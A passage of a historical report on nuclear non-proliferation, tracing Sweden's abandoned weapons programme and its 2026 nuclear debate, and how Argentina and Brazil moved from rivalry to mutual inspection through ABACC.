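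Regular inspections held back the larger facilities. After 1977 Taiwan did not reopen the hot lab, and American visitors in 1979 found nothing wrong. But INER still began a new reprocessing facility, even though the Americans had a right of unlimited access throughout the 1980s. The Americans needed an informant to tell them what the inspectors missed. Albright told Cheung that, after years of a "cat-and-mouse game", Chang gave Washington evidence Taiwan could not deny. American officials kept visiting after Lee signed his memorandum, and the State Department's papers from October 1988 include two on visits to the Chungshan Institute. By the end of that year, according to The Diplomat, the Americans no longer had significant concerns.

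This kind of information takes a long time to obtain. The CIA first telephoned Chang in 1969 or 1970, when he was a student at Oak Ridge. He turned down the caller's invitation to lunch and did not begin to report regularly until about fourteen years later.

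## Sweden, 1945 to 1972: a neutral state that talked itself out of the bomb

When Norway and Denmark joined NATO in 1949, Sweden stayed outside, avoiding alliances in peacetime so that it could be neutral in war. It had no American treaty, so US officials could not threaten to withdraw a guarantee, as they could with South Korea. Sweden worked towards a nuclear weapon for more than twenty years, then gave up the effort after a long public argument of a kind that Park Chung-hee and Chiang Ching-kuo never allowed.

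### The Swedish line

A couple of weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Swedish military leaders asked the newly founded defence research institute, FOA, how Sweden might use the new technology. Thomas Jonter, a Stockholm University professor who has worked extensively in the Swedish archives, tells the story in *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019). According to The National Interest, an American magazine, an advisory committee of experts on atomic energy followed in November 1945. FOA's first report on the subject, in 1948, was optimistic because Sweden had capable scientists and large deposits of low-grade uranium, though it would have to invest heavily.

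The programme's supporters feared a Soviet attack. Bergenäs writes in a 2010 brief for NTI that Sweden could not hope to match Soviet conventional forces, which made small battlefield nuclear weapons increasingly attractive. Officers and some leading Social Democrats argued that Sweden could stay neutral only with strong, nuclear-armed forces.

In 1947 the government created a company, AB Atomenergi, to develop civilian nuclear power, and in 1949 FOA and the company divided the work. FOA took charge of weapons research, while AB Atomenergi was to build the reactors and a reprocessing plant. The company was also to find out whether Sweden could get heavy water without letting the supplier inspect its use, according to Jonter's *スウェーデンと原爆* ("Sweden and the atomic bomb", 2020, in Japanese). The civilian programme was thus designed to give Sweden the means to make a weapon if its parliament,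 the Riksdag, ever decided to have one.

The United States strictly controlled exports of nuclear materials and equipment, especially to a buyer that might want a weapon, so Sweden chose reactors that could run on natural uranium. These reactors use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. *Sweden has long opposed nuclear weapons* (2024) calls the plan to make plutonium for a bomb without foreign help, using Swedish uranium in Swedish heavy-water reactors, "the Swedish line". The same reactors could produce both energy and weapons-grade plutonium if operators changed the fuel often, so American export controls helped push Sweden towards a type of reactor that suited a weapons programme.

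During the 1950s and 1960s, AB Atomenergi built heavy-water reactors at Ågesta, south of Stockholm, and Marviken, near Norrköping, along with a uranium plant and a fuel-element factory. FOA concluded in 1955 that Sweden could build a weapon once it had the plutonium. It planned for 100 tactical weapons, which Saab fighter aircraft would carry.

### How near Sweden came

Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, estimates that by 1968 Sweden could have produced nuclear weapons "within a few years". Paul Cole's *Atomic Bombast* suggests Sweden was closer, describing it as a "virtual" nuclear state whose researchers knew how to produce sophisticated weapons without testing them. Bergenäs, who draws on Cole, writes that Swedish designers had finished their main technical work by the late 1950s and that plans for deploying the weapons were complete.

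Cole mostly measures knowledge, and Sweden's plants were much less advanced. According to Jonter's 2019 article, when Sweden signed the NPT in 1968 it had no reprocessing plant and no assured supply of heavy water, and its aircraft needed further development before they could carry the bombs. Norway could not guarantee enough heavy water, and Sweden never built the plant it had planned at Ljungaverk, in the north. Ågesta used Norwegian and American heavy water, for civilian purposes only. Marviken never went into operation.

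According to Jonter's Japanese paper, fuelling Ågesta and Marviken with American enriched uranium also meant that Sweden could no longer use either reactor to make weapons-grade plutonium. By the mid-1960s, Sweden therefore had weapon designers but no practical source of plutonium. Taiwan in 1988 had a suitable reactor, a stock of used fuel and an unfinished reprocessing facility, so it was probably nearer to a bomb than Sweden ever was. For Sweden, "within a few years" is a fair estimate only if the government had ordered a weapon, built a reprocessing plant and found fuel and heavy water that came without conditions.

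### Erlander's postponements

Tage Erlander, the Social Democrat who was prime minister from 1946 to 1969, at first wanted Sweden to have nuclear weapons. He had studied physics at university and read scientific papers on the subject, which he discussed with leading physicists, including Niels Bohr.

Only a small circle of politicians, officers and scientists discussed the plans until 1954, when the supreme commander, Nils Swedlund, published a report calling for nuclear weapons. He wanted them mainly for use against an invasion, but thought they could also deter one. The political parties then had to take sides. By 1955 the Conservatives were in favour, the Liberals were sympathetic but uncommitted, and the Centre Party had no position.

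Erlander's party was split. Inga Thorsson, who led its women's federation, campaigned against the bomb. Östen Undén, the foreign minister, argued that Swedish nuclear weapons might tempt the Soviet Union to launch a pre-emptive nuclear attack.

In February 1956 Erlander asked the party's board to put off a decision until 1958. He argued that the government did not yet know enough about the technology, and that a Swedish decision to build the bomb would complicate disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. Thorsson and a cabinet minister, Ulla Lindström, walked out, but the board agreed. The delay suited both factions because supporters of the bomb could continue the technical work while opponents kept campaigning.

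In December 1957 Undén wrote in his diary that Erlander, who had favoured tactical nuclear weapons for the Swedish forces, now said he was almost against them. Erlander did not announce his change of mind, even to other party leaders, because he wanted a broad agreement first.

By 1958 Swedish scientists were confident they could build a bomb. That July FOA drew up two research plans, one for designing a nuclear device and one for protecting Sweden against nuclear attack. The Riksdag gave FOA more money for protection research and left the question of acquiring weapons open. Erlander called this policy "freedom of action". The Liberals and the Centre Party agreed that it was too early to decide, and the Conservatives, who wanted tactical weapons, did not insist on a decision.

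Protection research was hard to separate from weapons research, since researchers cannot plan protection against a weapon without knowing how it works. Bergenäs writes that the government prohibited research and development of nuclear weapons in 1958. Jonter finds that FOA kept studying weapon designs and estimating production costs after the ban, and that protection research was in practice a cover for keeping the option open. The two accounts are compatible because the rule was real but loose. The Riksdag kept supporting it for several years.

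In late 1958 Erlander set up a party committee with members from both sides of the debate. Its secretary was Olof Palme, who succeeded Erlander as prime minister in 1969. Palme found a compromise the opponents could accept: a larger programme of protection research, no work aimed directly at making weapons, and no decision before the mid-1960s. Within days of the committee's report in December 1959, the Liberals and the Centre Party took similar positions. From then on only the Conservatives and the supreme commander pressed for the bomb.

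The opponents used the time to organise. In 1958 a group of 21 authors, academics and church leaders signed a petition that led to a national campaign. The campaign barred communists from speaking for it or holding prominent positions, so that nobody could discredit it as a communist front. Swedish newspapers and magazines published nearly 3,000 articles on the question between 1954 and 1959.

In a 1957 poll, 40 per cent of Swedes supported the nuclear option and 36 per cent opposed it. By 1965, only 17 per cent supported it and 69 per cent opposed it.

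### The armed forces and the treaty

The generals' enthusiasm faded in the same years. The United States under President Kennedy was moving away from massive retaliation, the doctrine of answering an attack with large-scale nuclear strikes at the start of a war, and Swedish planners also began to expect nuclear weapons to play a smaller role.

Money mattered at least as much. The army and navy feared that most of the nuclear budget would go to the air force. The air force was developing an expensive new fighter and feared that a nuclear programme would force it to cut or cancel the aircraft. In 1965 the supreme commander, General Torsten Rapp, declared the bomb a political matter and asked only for money to continue research. Rapp kept making such requests in the mid-1960s and Erlander kept delaying his answer, according to the National Security Archive's *Will Sweden Go Nuclear?*.

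Undén and Erlander meanwhile made disarmament a central aim of Swedish foreign policy. In December 1961 the UN General Assembly adopted a Swedish proposal to ask governments under what conditions they would agree to do without nuclear weapons. Sweden replied that it would join a nuclear-free zone in Europe if the nuclear powers agreed to stop testing.

The Riksdag settled the question in 1968, ten years after it had adopted freedom of action. A parliamentary defence committee had recommended against acquiring nuclear weapons. Its non-socialist members had resigned the month before it reported, over the size of the defence budget rather than nuclear weapons. The defence minister agreed that acquiring the weapons would not serve Sweden's security at that time.

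Sweden signed the NPT on 19 August 1968, a day before Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia, and still ratified it in 1970. But during the negotiations it had joined West Germany and Italy in insisting that members be able to withdraw at three months' notice if extraordinary events threatened their supreme interests.

Historians do not agree on exactly when the programme ended. Bergenäs thinks it safe to say that weapons work had stopped by the time Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but finds it hard to be more precise because offensive and defensive research overlapped. Jonter's *Sweden and the Bomb* (2001) and *Nuclear weapons research in Sweden*, a report for the Swedish nuclear inspectorate (SKI), both follow the plans until 1972. SKI planned to add that history to Sweden's declaration under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, as evidence that the country no longer aimed to make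 nuclear weapons.

### What the United States discouraged and what it sold

The United States wanted Sweden to be well armed but without a bomb of its own. In April 1960 President Eisenhower approved the National Security Council's *Statement of U.S. Policy Toward Scandinavia (Denmark, Norway and Sweden)*, which told officials to be ready to sell Sweden modern weapons, but to provide no nuclear warheads and to "discourage Sweden from producing its own nuclear weapons". The statement predicted that a Swedish bomb would be slow and costly to build without foreign designs and equipment, and would take money from conventional forces that were by far the most effective in Scandinavia. It also noted that a Swedish bomb might encourage Denmark and Norway to accept nuclear warheads, which both had refused. Jonter gives more weight to another American worry, that if a peaceful democracy like Sweden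 built the bomb, other countries would be much more likely to follow.

The Swedish government's Commission on Neutrality Policy investigated Cold War military contacts with the West. Its report, *Had There Been a War* (1994), found that on a few occasions in the late 1950s senior American officers suggested that the United States might supply Sweden with nuclear weapons in an emergency. The State Department took nearly the opposite view, but a Swedish general who heard such a remark had less reason to insist on a Swedish bomb, whether or not the officer had the authority to make it.

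American influence came mainly from arms sales. In the 1959 fiscal year Sweden bought 2,000 Sidewinder missiles for $10.2 million, and that December it asked about buying or manufacturing other advanced missiles. Jonter writes that American officials let the Swedes know, mostly through informal channels, what they could do if they wanted the cooperation to continue. The Swedes could see what they might lose, and Jonter reports no explicit threat like the one Cyrus Vance made to Taiwan in 1978.

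Cheap fuel was another inducement, although the United States did not offer it to Sweden alone. At the end of the 1950s it lowered the price of enriched uranium, which made light-water reactors cheaper to run. It is harder to get weapons-grade plutonium from the used fuel of these reactors, which use ordinary water, than from that of heavy-water reactors. Buyers had to promise not to use the uranium for nuclear weapons. Sweden decided that a heavy-water programme was too expensive for civilian purposes when light-water reactors were cheaper.

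Jonter calls the price cut a decisive American measure, and the case for this is strong. The weapons programme depended on a civilian programme that had its own reasons for building heavy-water reactors. Once light-water reactors were cheaper to run, anyone who wanted to keep the heavy-water programme would have had to defend it as a weapons project, in a country where most people had turned against the bomb. Some of the appeal of light-water reactors may have had nothing to do with American policy. But Canada still sold heavy-water reactors to South Korea in the 1970s, and Sweden would probably not have dropped them so readily if it had been unable to buy enriched fuel cheaply.

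When the United States restricted nuclear exports, Sweden planned to do without them. The price cut made Sweden a customer for American fuel, which came with conditions, and gave the company that was to have produced plutonium for the bomb a financial interest in accepting them.

The United States also offered Sweden a role in disarmament. In June 1961 a Swedish diplomat at the UN reported that Washington was considering Sweden for a seat on an enlarged disarmament committee in Geneva. According to Jonter, the thinking was that Sweden would give up the bomb only if it took part in disarmament and could hope for results. Sweden joined in March 1962 and put Alva Myrdal in charge of its disarmament policy. Offering the seat required almost nothing of the United States, though Erlander had by then turned against the bomb in private.

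### The disputed guarantee

Some writers say that the United States secretly promised to defend Sweden, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and that this made a Swedish bomb unnecessary. *Sweden and the erosion of the nuclear taboo*, a 2026 analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW, states as fact that Sweden secretly received American security assurances in the 1960s, including nuclear guarantees. Bergenäs says only that "some analysts suggest" there was such a deal.

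The documents support a much weaker claim. The first draft of the 1960 policy committed the United States to be ready to defend Sweden against Soviet attack, together with NATO countries if possible. Christian Herter, the secretary of state, asked how the United States could do so without first telling Sweden and the NATO allies. Telling them would raise the question of defending other states, such as Austria. Eisenhower had the paragraph removed for further study.

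The version Eisenhower approved that November was more careful. If the Soviet Union attacked Sweden during a general war, the United States would "encourage and assist" Swedish resistance, as long as this did not compromise its NATO commitments. If the Soviet Union attacked Sweden alone, the United States would be prepared to help as part of a NATO or UN response. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the United States to be ready to act alone if necessary, but Eisenhower chose the weaker wording.

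A footnote restricted the sentence on an isolated attack to American planning, as opposed to planning within NATO. The paragraph did not mention nuclear weapons. According to the State Department's published edition, President Kennedy rescinded the whole policy paper on 2 May 1962. The Commission on Neutrality Policy found no later American policy paper on Scandinavia and thought that the 1960 paper might still have applied later in the decade. The rescission makes this doubtful, although American officials may well have kept the same intention.

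Jonter finds no evidence that anyone told the Swedish government of the American intention. A private plan to help another country is neither a security guarantee nor even a security assurance, because it involves no promise to that country's government. But the record is incomplete. When the Commission reported in 1994, much American material from the late 1950s and the 1960s was still secret, including parts of the State Department's analysis of the disputed paragraph.

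Jonter argues that the Swedish military command noticed a friendlier American attitude and concluded that the American nuclear umbrella now covered Sweden. Most Swedish military planning after 1960, he writes, assumed that the United States would come to Sweden's aid. The planners had reasons to think so, since in the early 1960s the defence staff had a secure telex link to the American air force in Wiesbaden and about thirty people assigned to liaison work with foreign forces in wartime.

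The Commission found less clear-cut evidence. It saw no sign in Swedish war plans of preparations for cooperation with the West, and little expectation of rapid help. In 1965 the supreme commander wrote that Sweden, unlike members of an alliance, could not count on outside assistance, though he thought the great powers would have an interest in providing it. Swedish officers probably thought American help was likely but never felt they could rely on it.

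The 1968 defence committee made the clearest Swedish statement publicly, writing that Sweden was in effect under the nuclear umbrella in much the same way as its neighbours. It reasoned that an enemy would attack Sweden only as part of a larger war, and would then risk another great power using nuclear weapons against the invasion. This reasoning did not depend on a secret promise. Cole (1994), in *Sweden Without the Bomb*, calls the idea that NATO's umbrella somehow protected Sweden "a most astonishing logic". The committee's guess about Soviet caution was reasonable, but a country without American allies next door could not have made it so comfortably.

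### Weighing the causes

Jonter attributes the outcome to public opposition, conflict between the civilian and military aims, and American discouragement. He also finds it hard to imagine the reversal without Erlander's skilful management. Cole, writing for the RAND Corporation, gives more credit to a group of defence specialists and their strategic reasoning. He suggests that the best way to keep a state from acquiring nuclear weapons may be to improve its grasp of nuclear strategy. Jonter has the better sources. In *Explaining Nuclear Forbearance*, the Wilson Center's summary of a talk, he objects that earlier general studies relied heavily on published works in English. But Cole's point still holds in Jonter's own account, because the officers did change their view of what nuclear weapons were for.

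Judging by the dates, domestic politics probably mattered most. Erlander told Undén of his doubts in December 1957, before the national campaign began and more than two years before Eisenhower approved the policy of discouragement. Slightly more Swedes supported the bomb than opposed it in 1957. The most likely reasons for Erlander's change of mind are his reading, Undén's objections and the danger of a party split.

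His doubts might have mattered little if the plutonium had been ready. Combining the bomb with civilian power had looked like an advantage in the early 1950s, but it made the work slow and complicated. The delays gave Erlander a truthful reason to postpone and gave opponents time to win over the public. Cheap American fuel then removed the civilian justification for the reactors that the bomb needed, so a later government could not easily have restarted the programme.

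Belief in American help mattered less to Erlander than to the officers and Conservatives he had to persuade. It made it easier for them to give up a weapon they had wanted for ten years. The Soviet threat had also eased, so Sweden was safer in 1968 than in 1954, with or without an American promise. The Commission points out that West Germany had rearmed within NATO, that the Soviet navy had shifted its emphasis from the Baltic to the Arctic, and that the superpowers had grown more cautious after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

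### NATO and the debate of 2026

Sweden joined NATO in 2024, so a treaty now gives it the American protection that the 1968 committee had only inferred. It also sits on the Nuclear Planning Group, where the allies shape NATO's nuclear policy. In October 2025, Swedish Gripen fighters took part for the first time in exercises in which conventional aircraft escort and protect allied nuclear missions.

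Doubts about the guarantee came almost at once. *Nuclear arms control, non-proliferation and disarmament in the Nordic region* (Brodén, Jonter and colleagues, 2025) observed that European leaders were reconsidering American commitments because of President Trump's scepticism towards international cooperation. That October, General Michael Claesson, the chief of defence, denied reports that Sweden might revive its weapons programme, saying "there is no plan to restart that right now" (Allen, 2025, *Sweden's Top General Sets Record Straight on Rumors Over Nuclear Weapons Program*).

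The argument became public again on 10 January 2026, when the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* published an article calling for a debate on Swedish nuclear weapons. The article raised concerns about unpredictable American policy and about who might come to power in France and Britain. At the end of the month the prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, confirmed that Sweden was talking to Paris and London about extending their nuclear umbrellas to other European states. In early February Claesson said that Europe should consider developing its own deterrent to reduce its military dependence on the United States. Later that month the defence minister, Pål Jonson, said that Sweden should allow nuclear weapons on its territory in wartime, but did not say whose.

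Jonson's statement was a clear change from 2022, when Sweden applied to join NATO and its Social Democratic government had ruled out nuclear weapons on Swedish soil, with the support of the parties that now govern. OSW reports that neither the United States nor France plans to station nuclear weapons in Sweden permanently, though neither excludes flights over the country or temporary visits by aircraft carrying them. In a January 2026 poll by the Swedish firm Novus, 55 per cent of respondents opposed deploying American nuclear weapons in Sweden and 41 per cent supported it.

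A Swedish bomb is much less popular. In another Novus poll, 17 per cent supported one and 68 per cent opposed it, almost the same as in 1965. The questions may have differed, but in South Korea, which has had an American guarantee for decades, about two-thirds of people want their country to have its own bomb. Swedes who doubt the United States have so far looked mostly to France and Britain for protection.

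Before the September 2026 election, OSW expected the talks with Paris and London to continue even if the Social Democrats won. Going back to a national programme would be slow in any case. Sweden has three nuclear power plants, and the American company Westinghouse owns a factory at Västerås that makes fuel assemblies, but the country does not enrich uranium.

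## Argentina and Brazil, 1977 to 1994: rivals who inspected each other

In the 1970s the armed forces of Argentina and Brazil had contingency plans for war with each other. Generals ruled both countries, neither had joined the NPT, and by the end of the decade both were working on nuclear plants outside international inspection. In 1991 they founded the only two-country agency that sends each country's inspectors into the other's nuclear plants.

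Argentina and Brazil had long competed for prestige in South America, and from the mid-1960s they quarrelled over the Paraná river. Brazil and Paraguay planned a giant hydroelectric dam at Itaipu, a few kilometres upstream of the Argentine border. Argentina feared that the dam would lower the water at Corpus, where it wanted to build its own. Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation*, count four failed attempts between 1967 and 1979 to draft a nuclear agreement. In 1974 Brazil's foreign minister recommended cooperation to President Ernesto Geisel. Bandarra (2025), in *“A verification cotton” between crystals*, quotes Geisel's handwritten reply that cooperation would have to wait until "pending issues", including Itaipu, were resolved.

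Neither country had an ally protecting it from the other. Both belonged to the Inter-American Treaty of Reciprocal Assistance, a defence pact that included the United States, but no American troops were stationed between them. In 1982 Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, which Argentines call the Malvinas, and Britain sent a fleet to retake them. President Reagan held that the pact did not apply because Argentina had started the war, and he backed Britain. The United States therefore lacked the leverage it had in South Korea, where it could threaten to withdraw a security guarantee. It could refuse to supply nuclear technology, and both governments resented that more than they feared each other's nuclear programmes.

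### Plants that no inspector saw

Argentina built a uranium enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, and worked on reprocessing at Ezeiza, near Buenos Aires. It kept Pilcaniyeu secret until November 1983, when the outgoing military government announced that it could enrich uranium.

Brazil had two nuclear programmes. In 1975 it signed a contract with West Germany for eight power reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology, all under IAEA safeguards. As that deal faltered, the armed forces began a "parallel" programme in about 1979 that no foreigner inspected. According to *The Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina* (Goldemberg, Feu Alvim and Mafra, 2018), the navy worked on centrifuges, the air force on laser enrichment, and the army on a graphite reactor that could have produced plutonium. Much of the money came from selling uranium concentrate to Iraq in exchange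 for oil. Only the navy's project succeeded, and Brazil announced in 1987 that it too could enrich uranium.

Both governments also claimed a right to "peaceful nuclear explosions" for engineering work such as digging canals. This claim worried other governments as much as the secret plants did, because a device that can dig a canal can also destroy a city.

José Goldemberg and his co-authors find no historical evidence that either country was effectively engaged in producing nuclear weapons. Some of the evidence in their article is hard to reconcile with that finding. In November 1984 General Venturini, who ran the secretariat of Brazil's National Security Council, signed a secret document that listed the production of nuclear explosives among the parallel programme's objectives. He said in 1995 that the explosives were for civil engineering. In September 1990 Goldemberg, then Brazil's science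 minister, revealed that the armed forces had given the president a 50-page classified plan for a weapons programme.

The finding holds if "effectively engaged" means making material and building a device. In this report's terms, Brazil had a latent programme that some of its officers hoped would go further. There is less evidence about Argentine intentions, although after Argentina's defeat in 1982 some of its officers discussed how nuclear weapons could help its claim to the Falklands.

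Each side watched the other without much alarm. A secret Brazilian study from about 1981 warned that Argentina could make a nuclear device sooner than Brazil, but Brazilian intelligence agents in Buenos Aires concluded the next year that Argentina was not building one. After the Pilcaniyeu announcement, a Brazilian diplomat studied the site's electricity supply and found it too small to power enrichment on a significant scale. American analysts were more worried. Americas Quarterly (2015) quotes a US intelligence estimate of September 1982 that an Argentine device could prompt Brazil to seek its own "as quickly as possible".

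### Findley's proposal and the river settlement

Paul Findley, a Republican congressman from Illinois, proposed an alternative to the NPT when he visited Buenos Aires and Brasília in August 1977. Argentina and Brazil would renounce nuclear explosives without signing any treaty, and each would let the other monitor its nuclear plants on site. Findley presented the idea to Argentina's president, General Jorge Videla, and Brazil's vice-president, and published it in the *Washington Post* in September.

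Brazilian officials dismissed Findley's proposal for mutual inspection as the initiative of a private citizen, and the Carter administration was also unenthusiastic. The Argentine foreign ministry liked it. Canada, an important supplier, had toughened its terms after India's 1974 test, and Argentine diplomats thought mutual inspection might satisfy the Canadians and ease the pressure on Argentina's programme. Bandarra considers Findley's influence on the later talks unclear. Mallea and colleagues give him more credit, because Argentine officials kept trying to interest Brazil in the idea in the following years. Argentina wanted mutual inspection from the beginning largely to reassure foreigners.

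The river dispute had to be settled first. General João Figueiredo, who had lived in Argentina as a child during his family's exile, became president of Brazil in 1979 and wanted to settle it within a year. Videla also wanted calm relations with Brazil, because Argentina had come close to war with Chile in late 1978. On 19 October 1979 Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay signed an agreement on water levels that allowed both dams to go ahead.

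Figueiredo went to Buenos Aires in May 1980, the first Brazilian president to visit since 1935, and signed an agreement on the peaceful uses of nuclear energy that provided for exchanges of information and experts. Dunlap (2022), in *ABACC to the future*, points out that neither government gave up a possible path to nuclear weapons, and the agreement did not provide for inspections. The two military governments were becoming friendlier in the same years that they started their secret enrichment work.

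The Falklands War then brought them closer. Brazil condemned the invasion but supported Argentina's legal claim to the islands, represented Argentine interests in London and made it harder for British warships to refuel on the Brazilian coast. Bandarra thinks the war changed whom the two countries feared, because both rewrote their military doctrines to focus on threats from outside the continent. Argentina privately warned Brazil of the Pilcaniyeu announcement in 1983, and Figueiredo replied with congratulations. Brazil also stepped up its enrichment work, but it did so to catch up in technology. Mallea and colleagues found no sign that Brazilian officials saw a military danger.

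### Four years of visits

Raúl Alfonsín, a civilian, became president of Argentina in December 1983. The next month an American diplomat told an Argentine colleague that nuclear relations with the United States "would improve substantially" if Argentina and Brazil publicly renounced nuclear explosives. The diplomat also suggested mutual inspection. The United States now supported Findley's idea and was offering an incentive for it.

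Brazil made the first move in May 1984, when Roberto Abdenur, a diplomat on the foreign minister's staff, unofficially proposed that the two countries jointly renounce nuclear explosions. Argentina agreed, but Abdenur's ministry could not win support from the rest of Figueiredo's government and had to withdraw the proposal.

Brazil returned to civilian rule in March 1985. The president-elect, Tancredo Neves, fell ill just before his inauguration and died in April, so his running mate, José Sarney, took over with a weak mandate and close ties to the military. In May, Argentina proposed mutual safeguards to Sarney's foreign minister. According to the Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust*, a collection of documents from these talks, Argentina wanted to assure each country that the other was not about to make a nuclear explosive, protect both countries' industrial secrets,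 and develop the two nuclear industries together.

The months before the presidents met were tense. In September newspapers reported that Brazil's army minister favoured building a bomb, and the worried Argentine ambassador asked to see the foreign minister. In October Argentine officials recorded that a Brazilian military aircraft bound for Chile had left its route and flown over Pilcaniyeu twice.

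Alfonsín and Sarney met at Foz do Iguaçu, on the border, at the end of November 1985. Alfonsín asked to visit the Itaipu dam, which Argentina had opposed for over a decade, and both presidents went. They declared that their nuclear programmes were exclusively peaceful. Argentina again proposed bilateral safeguards, but Brazil would agree only to a joint working group.

In August 1986 the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* reported that the Brazilian air force had drilled deep shafts for a nuclear test at Serra do Cachimbo, in the Amazon. Brazil told Argentina that the shafts were for storing nuclear waste. Adolfo Saracho, who ran nuclear affairs at the Argentine foreign ministry, recalled that relations were very good at the time and that his side did not ask for more. The Brazilian explanation was probably untrue. In September 1990 Brazil's next president, Fernando Collor, threw a spadeful of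 lime into a shaft at Cachimbo to mark the end of the country's pursuit of nuclear explosives. The Argentines may have doubted the explanation in 1986, but a shaft without a bomb was no immediate danger, and a public quarrel would have damaged talks that they wanted.

Alfonsín invited Sarney to Pilcaniyeu instead, and Sarney toured the plant in July 1987. That September Sarney sent an envoy, Rubens Ricupero, to tell Alfonsín that Brazil could enrich uranium, before announcing it to the world. In April 1988 Alfonsín visited the Brazilian navy's enrichment centre at Aramar. Sarney had invited him against the advice of Rex Nazareth, the head of Brazil's nuclear commission, who feared that one visit would lead to demands for more openness. That month the presidents also turned the working group into a permanent committee that would meet every 120 days. In November they visited the reprocessing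 plant at Ezeiza together.

Nazareth was right about where the presidents' visits would lead, but the visits themselves could not have revealed a diversion of uranium. Each one let the host show that he controlled the plant and was not ashamed of it, and gave engineers on both sides permission to follow.

### Three ways to inspect a rival

Bandarra sorts the proposals of these decades into three models:

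| Model | Proposals | Who would inspect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc inspections | Argentine engineer Jorge Cosentino, 1974; Findley, 1977; Alfonsín, 1985 | Each country's experts, in the other's plants | Visits, but no regular inspections |
| Regional verification | West Germany, 1974; Argentina, 1986 | A South American agency, open to other states | Never created |
| Bilateral verification | Collor and Menem, 1990 | A joint agency using inspectors from both countries | ABACC |

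While preparing to sell reactors to Brazil, West German officials had suggested a regional agency called SUDATOM, after Euratom, the European body that inspects civil nuclear plants. They did so partly because regional inspection would make it easier to export sensitive technology to a country outside the NPT. Brazil was not interested. Alfonsín's government revived the name in 1986 for a proposal that left open whether inspections would be regular or occasional and would have allowed other states to join.

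Carlos Menem succeeded Alfonsín in 1989, and Collor became president of Brazil in 1990. The new presidents went much further than the existing nuclear understandings, which foreign observers had feared they would let lapse. In September 1990 Collor renounced peaceful nuclear explosions at the United Nations. On 28 November he and Menem met at Foz do Iguaçu and approved a Common System of Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, backed by inspections.

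Technical experts had been drafting the common system for about a year. They expected each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other's plants, much as Findley had proposed. Marco Marzo, one of the experts, later recalled their surprise when the presidents said they wanted a separate organisation to run the system. If Argentine government inspectors found uranium missing in Brazil, one government would be accusing the other. A joint agency could report the same discrepancy as a technical problem and try to solve it before it caused a diplomatic dispute.

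A joint agency would also stand between the two countries and the IAEA. Brazilian officials in particular worried that foreign inspectors might steal industrial secrets. Bernardino Campos, a former naval officer, compared the agency to cotton packed between two crystals to keep them from breaking, which gave Bandarra's article its title. The governments did not want to go as far as Euratom, so they kept their national commissions, which would supply and train the inspectors.

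This explanation of why the two governments chose the bilateral model relies heavily on interviews with people who built the agency and are proud of it, but it is convincing because it accounts for the change from the experts' plan to the presidents' plan. Mutual visits had also given each country officials who knew the other's plants, and neither government would have gained much by bringing in neighbours that had little to inspect.

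### The treaties

Argentina and Brazil signed the agreement in Guadalajara, Mexico, in July 1991. It created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), with headquarters in Rio de Janeiro. The two countries renounced all nuclear explosives, reasoning that nobody could technically distinguish a peaceful device from a military one. In December 1991 they signed a four-party agreement with ABACC and the IAEA that put all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, as the NPT would have required, although neither had joined it. The Brazilian Congress took until early 1994 to ratify the four-party agreement, which came into force that March.

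The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean, opened for signature in 1967, but Argentina had never ratified it and Brazil had not waived a clause that let it postpone the treaty's entry into force. Both disliked provisions that let other members call for special inspections. After Argentina, Brazil and Chile secured amendments that left such inspections to the IAEA alone, the treaty took effect for Argentina in January 1994 and for Brazil in May. Argentina joined the NPT in February 1995 and Brazil in September 1998, which changed little in practice because inspections were already under way.

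### How an inspection works

ABACC is small. In 2015 it had 22 employees and 102 inspectors. The inspectors have regular jobs in their own countries' nuclear industries and laboratories and work for ABACC only during missions, when they may not take instructions from their governments. A commission of two Argentines and two Brazilians supervises ABACC, and a secretariat headed by one official from each country runs it. The two countries split its budget of about $5 million a year equally.

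To inspect the Brazilian enrichment plant at Resende, for example, ABACC's planners put the visit in their annual plan and arrange it with Brazil's nuclear commission and the IAEA. The secretariat chooses Argentine inspectors, who may well include an engineer from an Argentine fuel factory. They inspect the plant jointly with IAEA inspectors.

The inspectors first compare the operator's records with Brazil's official declaration. Suppose the plant began the period with 10,000 kilograms of uranium, received 30,000 and shipped out 28,000. It should have 12,000 kilograms left. The inspectors then weigh the cylinders of uranium gas and check the seals and camera recordings. If they find 11,990 kilograms, 10 are unaccounted for, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the stock. They have to judge whether ordinary errors in weighing and sampling could explain the gap and, if not, ask the operator about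 it.

Because weight does not show how far the plant has enriched the uranium, the inspectors also take radiation readings from outside the cylinders and collect a few gas samples for a laboratory. ABACC has no laboratories of its own, so an Argentine one may analyse the Brazilian samples. A cylinder that holds 1,000 kilograms of uranium at a declared 4 per cent should contain 40 kilograms of uranium-235. If the laboratory finds 5 per cent, the cylinder contains 50 kilograms, and the plant has enriched the uranium further than Brazil declared.

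The centrifuges are the most sensitive part to inspect, because the Brazilian navy wants to keep their design secret, yet inspectors must be sure that nobody is using them for undeclared enrichment. Goldemberg and colleagues report that devising a procedure that met both needs took many years of experiments with foreign laboratories. After an inspection, ABACC sends its accounting data to the national authorities and the IAEA. It tries to deal with any discrepancy before the IAEA does, which Goldemberg and colleagues admit is often difficult.

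In 2020 ABACC carried out 114 inspections, which took 889 days of inspectors' work, or nearly eight days per inspection. In 2015 it carried out 110, which took 806 days. Its staff also made 70 visits in 2020 to verify the design of plants, made 650 radiation and similar measurements and 177 weighings, and took 34 samples to test for uranium-235. The system covers 77 sites, 51 of them in Argentina. By its own count, ABACC reached its 3,000th inspection in 2018.

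Cross-inspection gives the inspectors a reason to be thorough, because an Argentine engineer does not want Brazil to have a bomb. It would be less useful if the two countries were colluding. In the 1980s, some American and European observers feared that Argentina and Brazil might build a weapon together. Only the IAEA's presence addresses that worry. IAEA inspectors at first doubted that ABACC could do technical verification, and Marzo recalled that it took three years to convince them.

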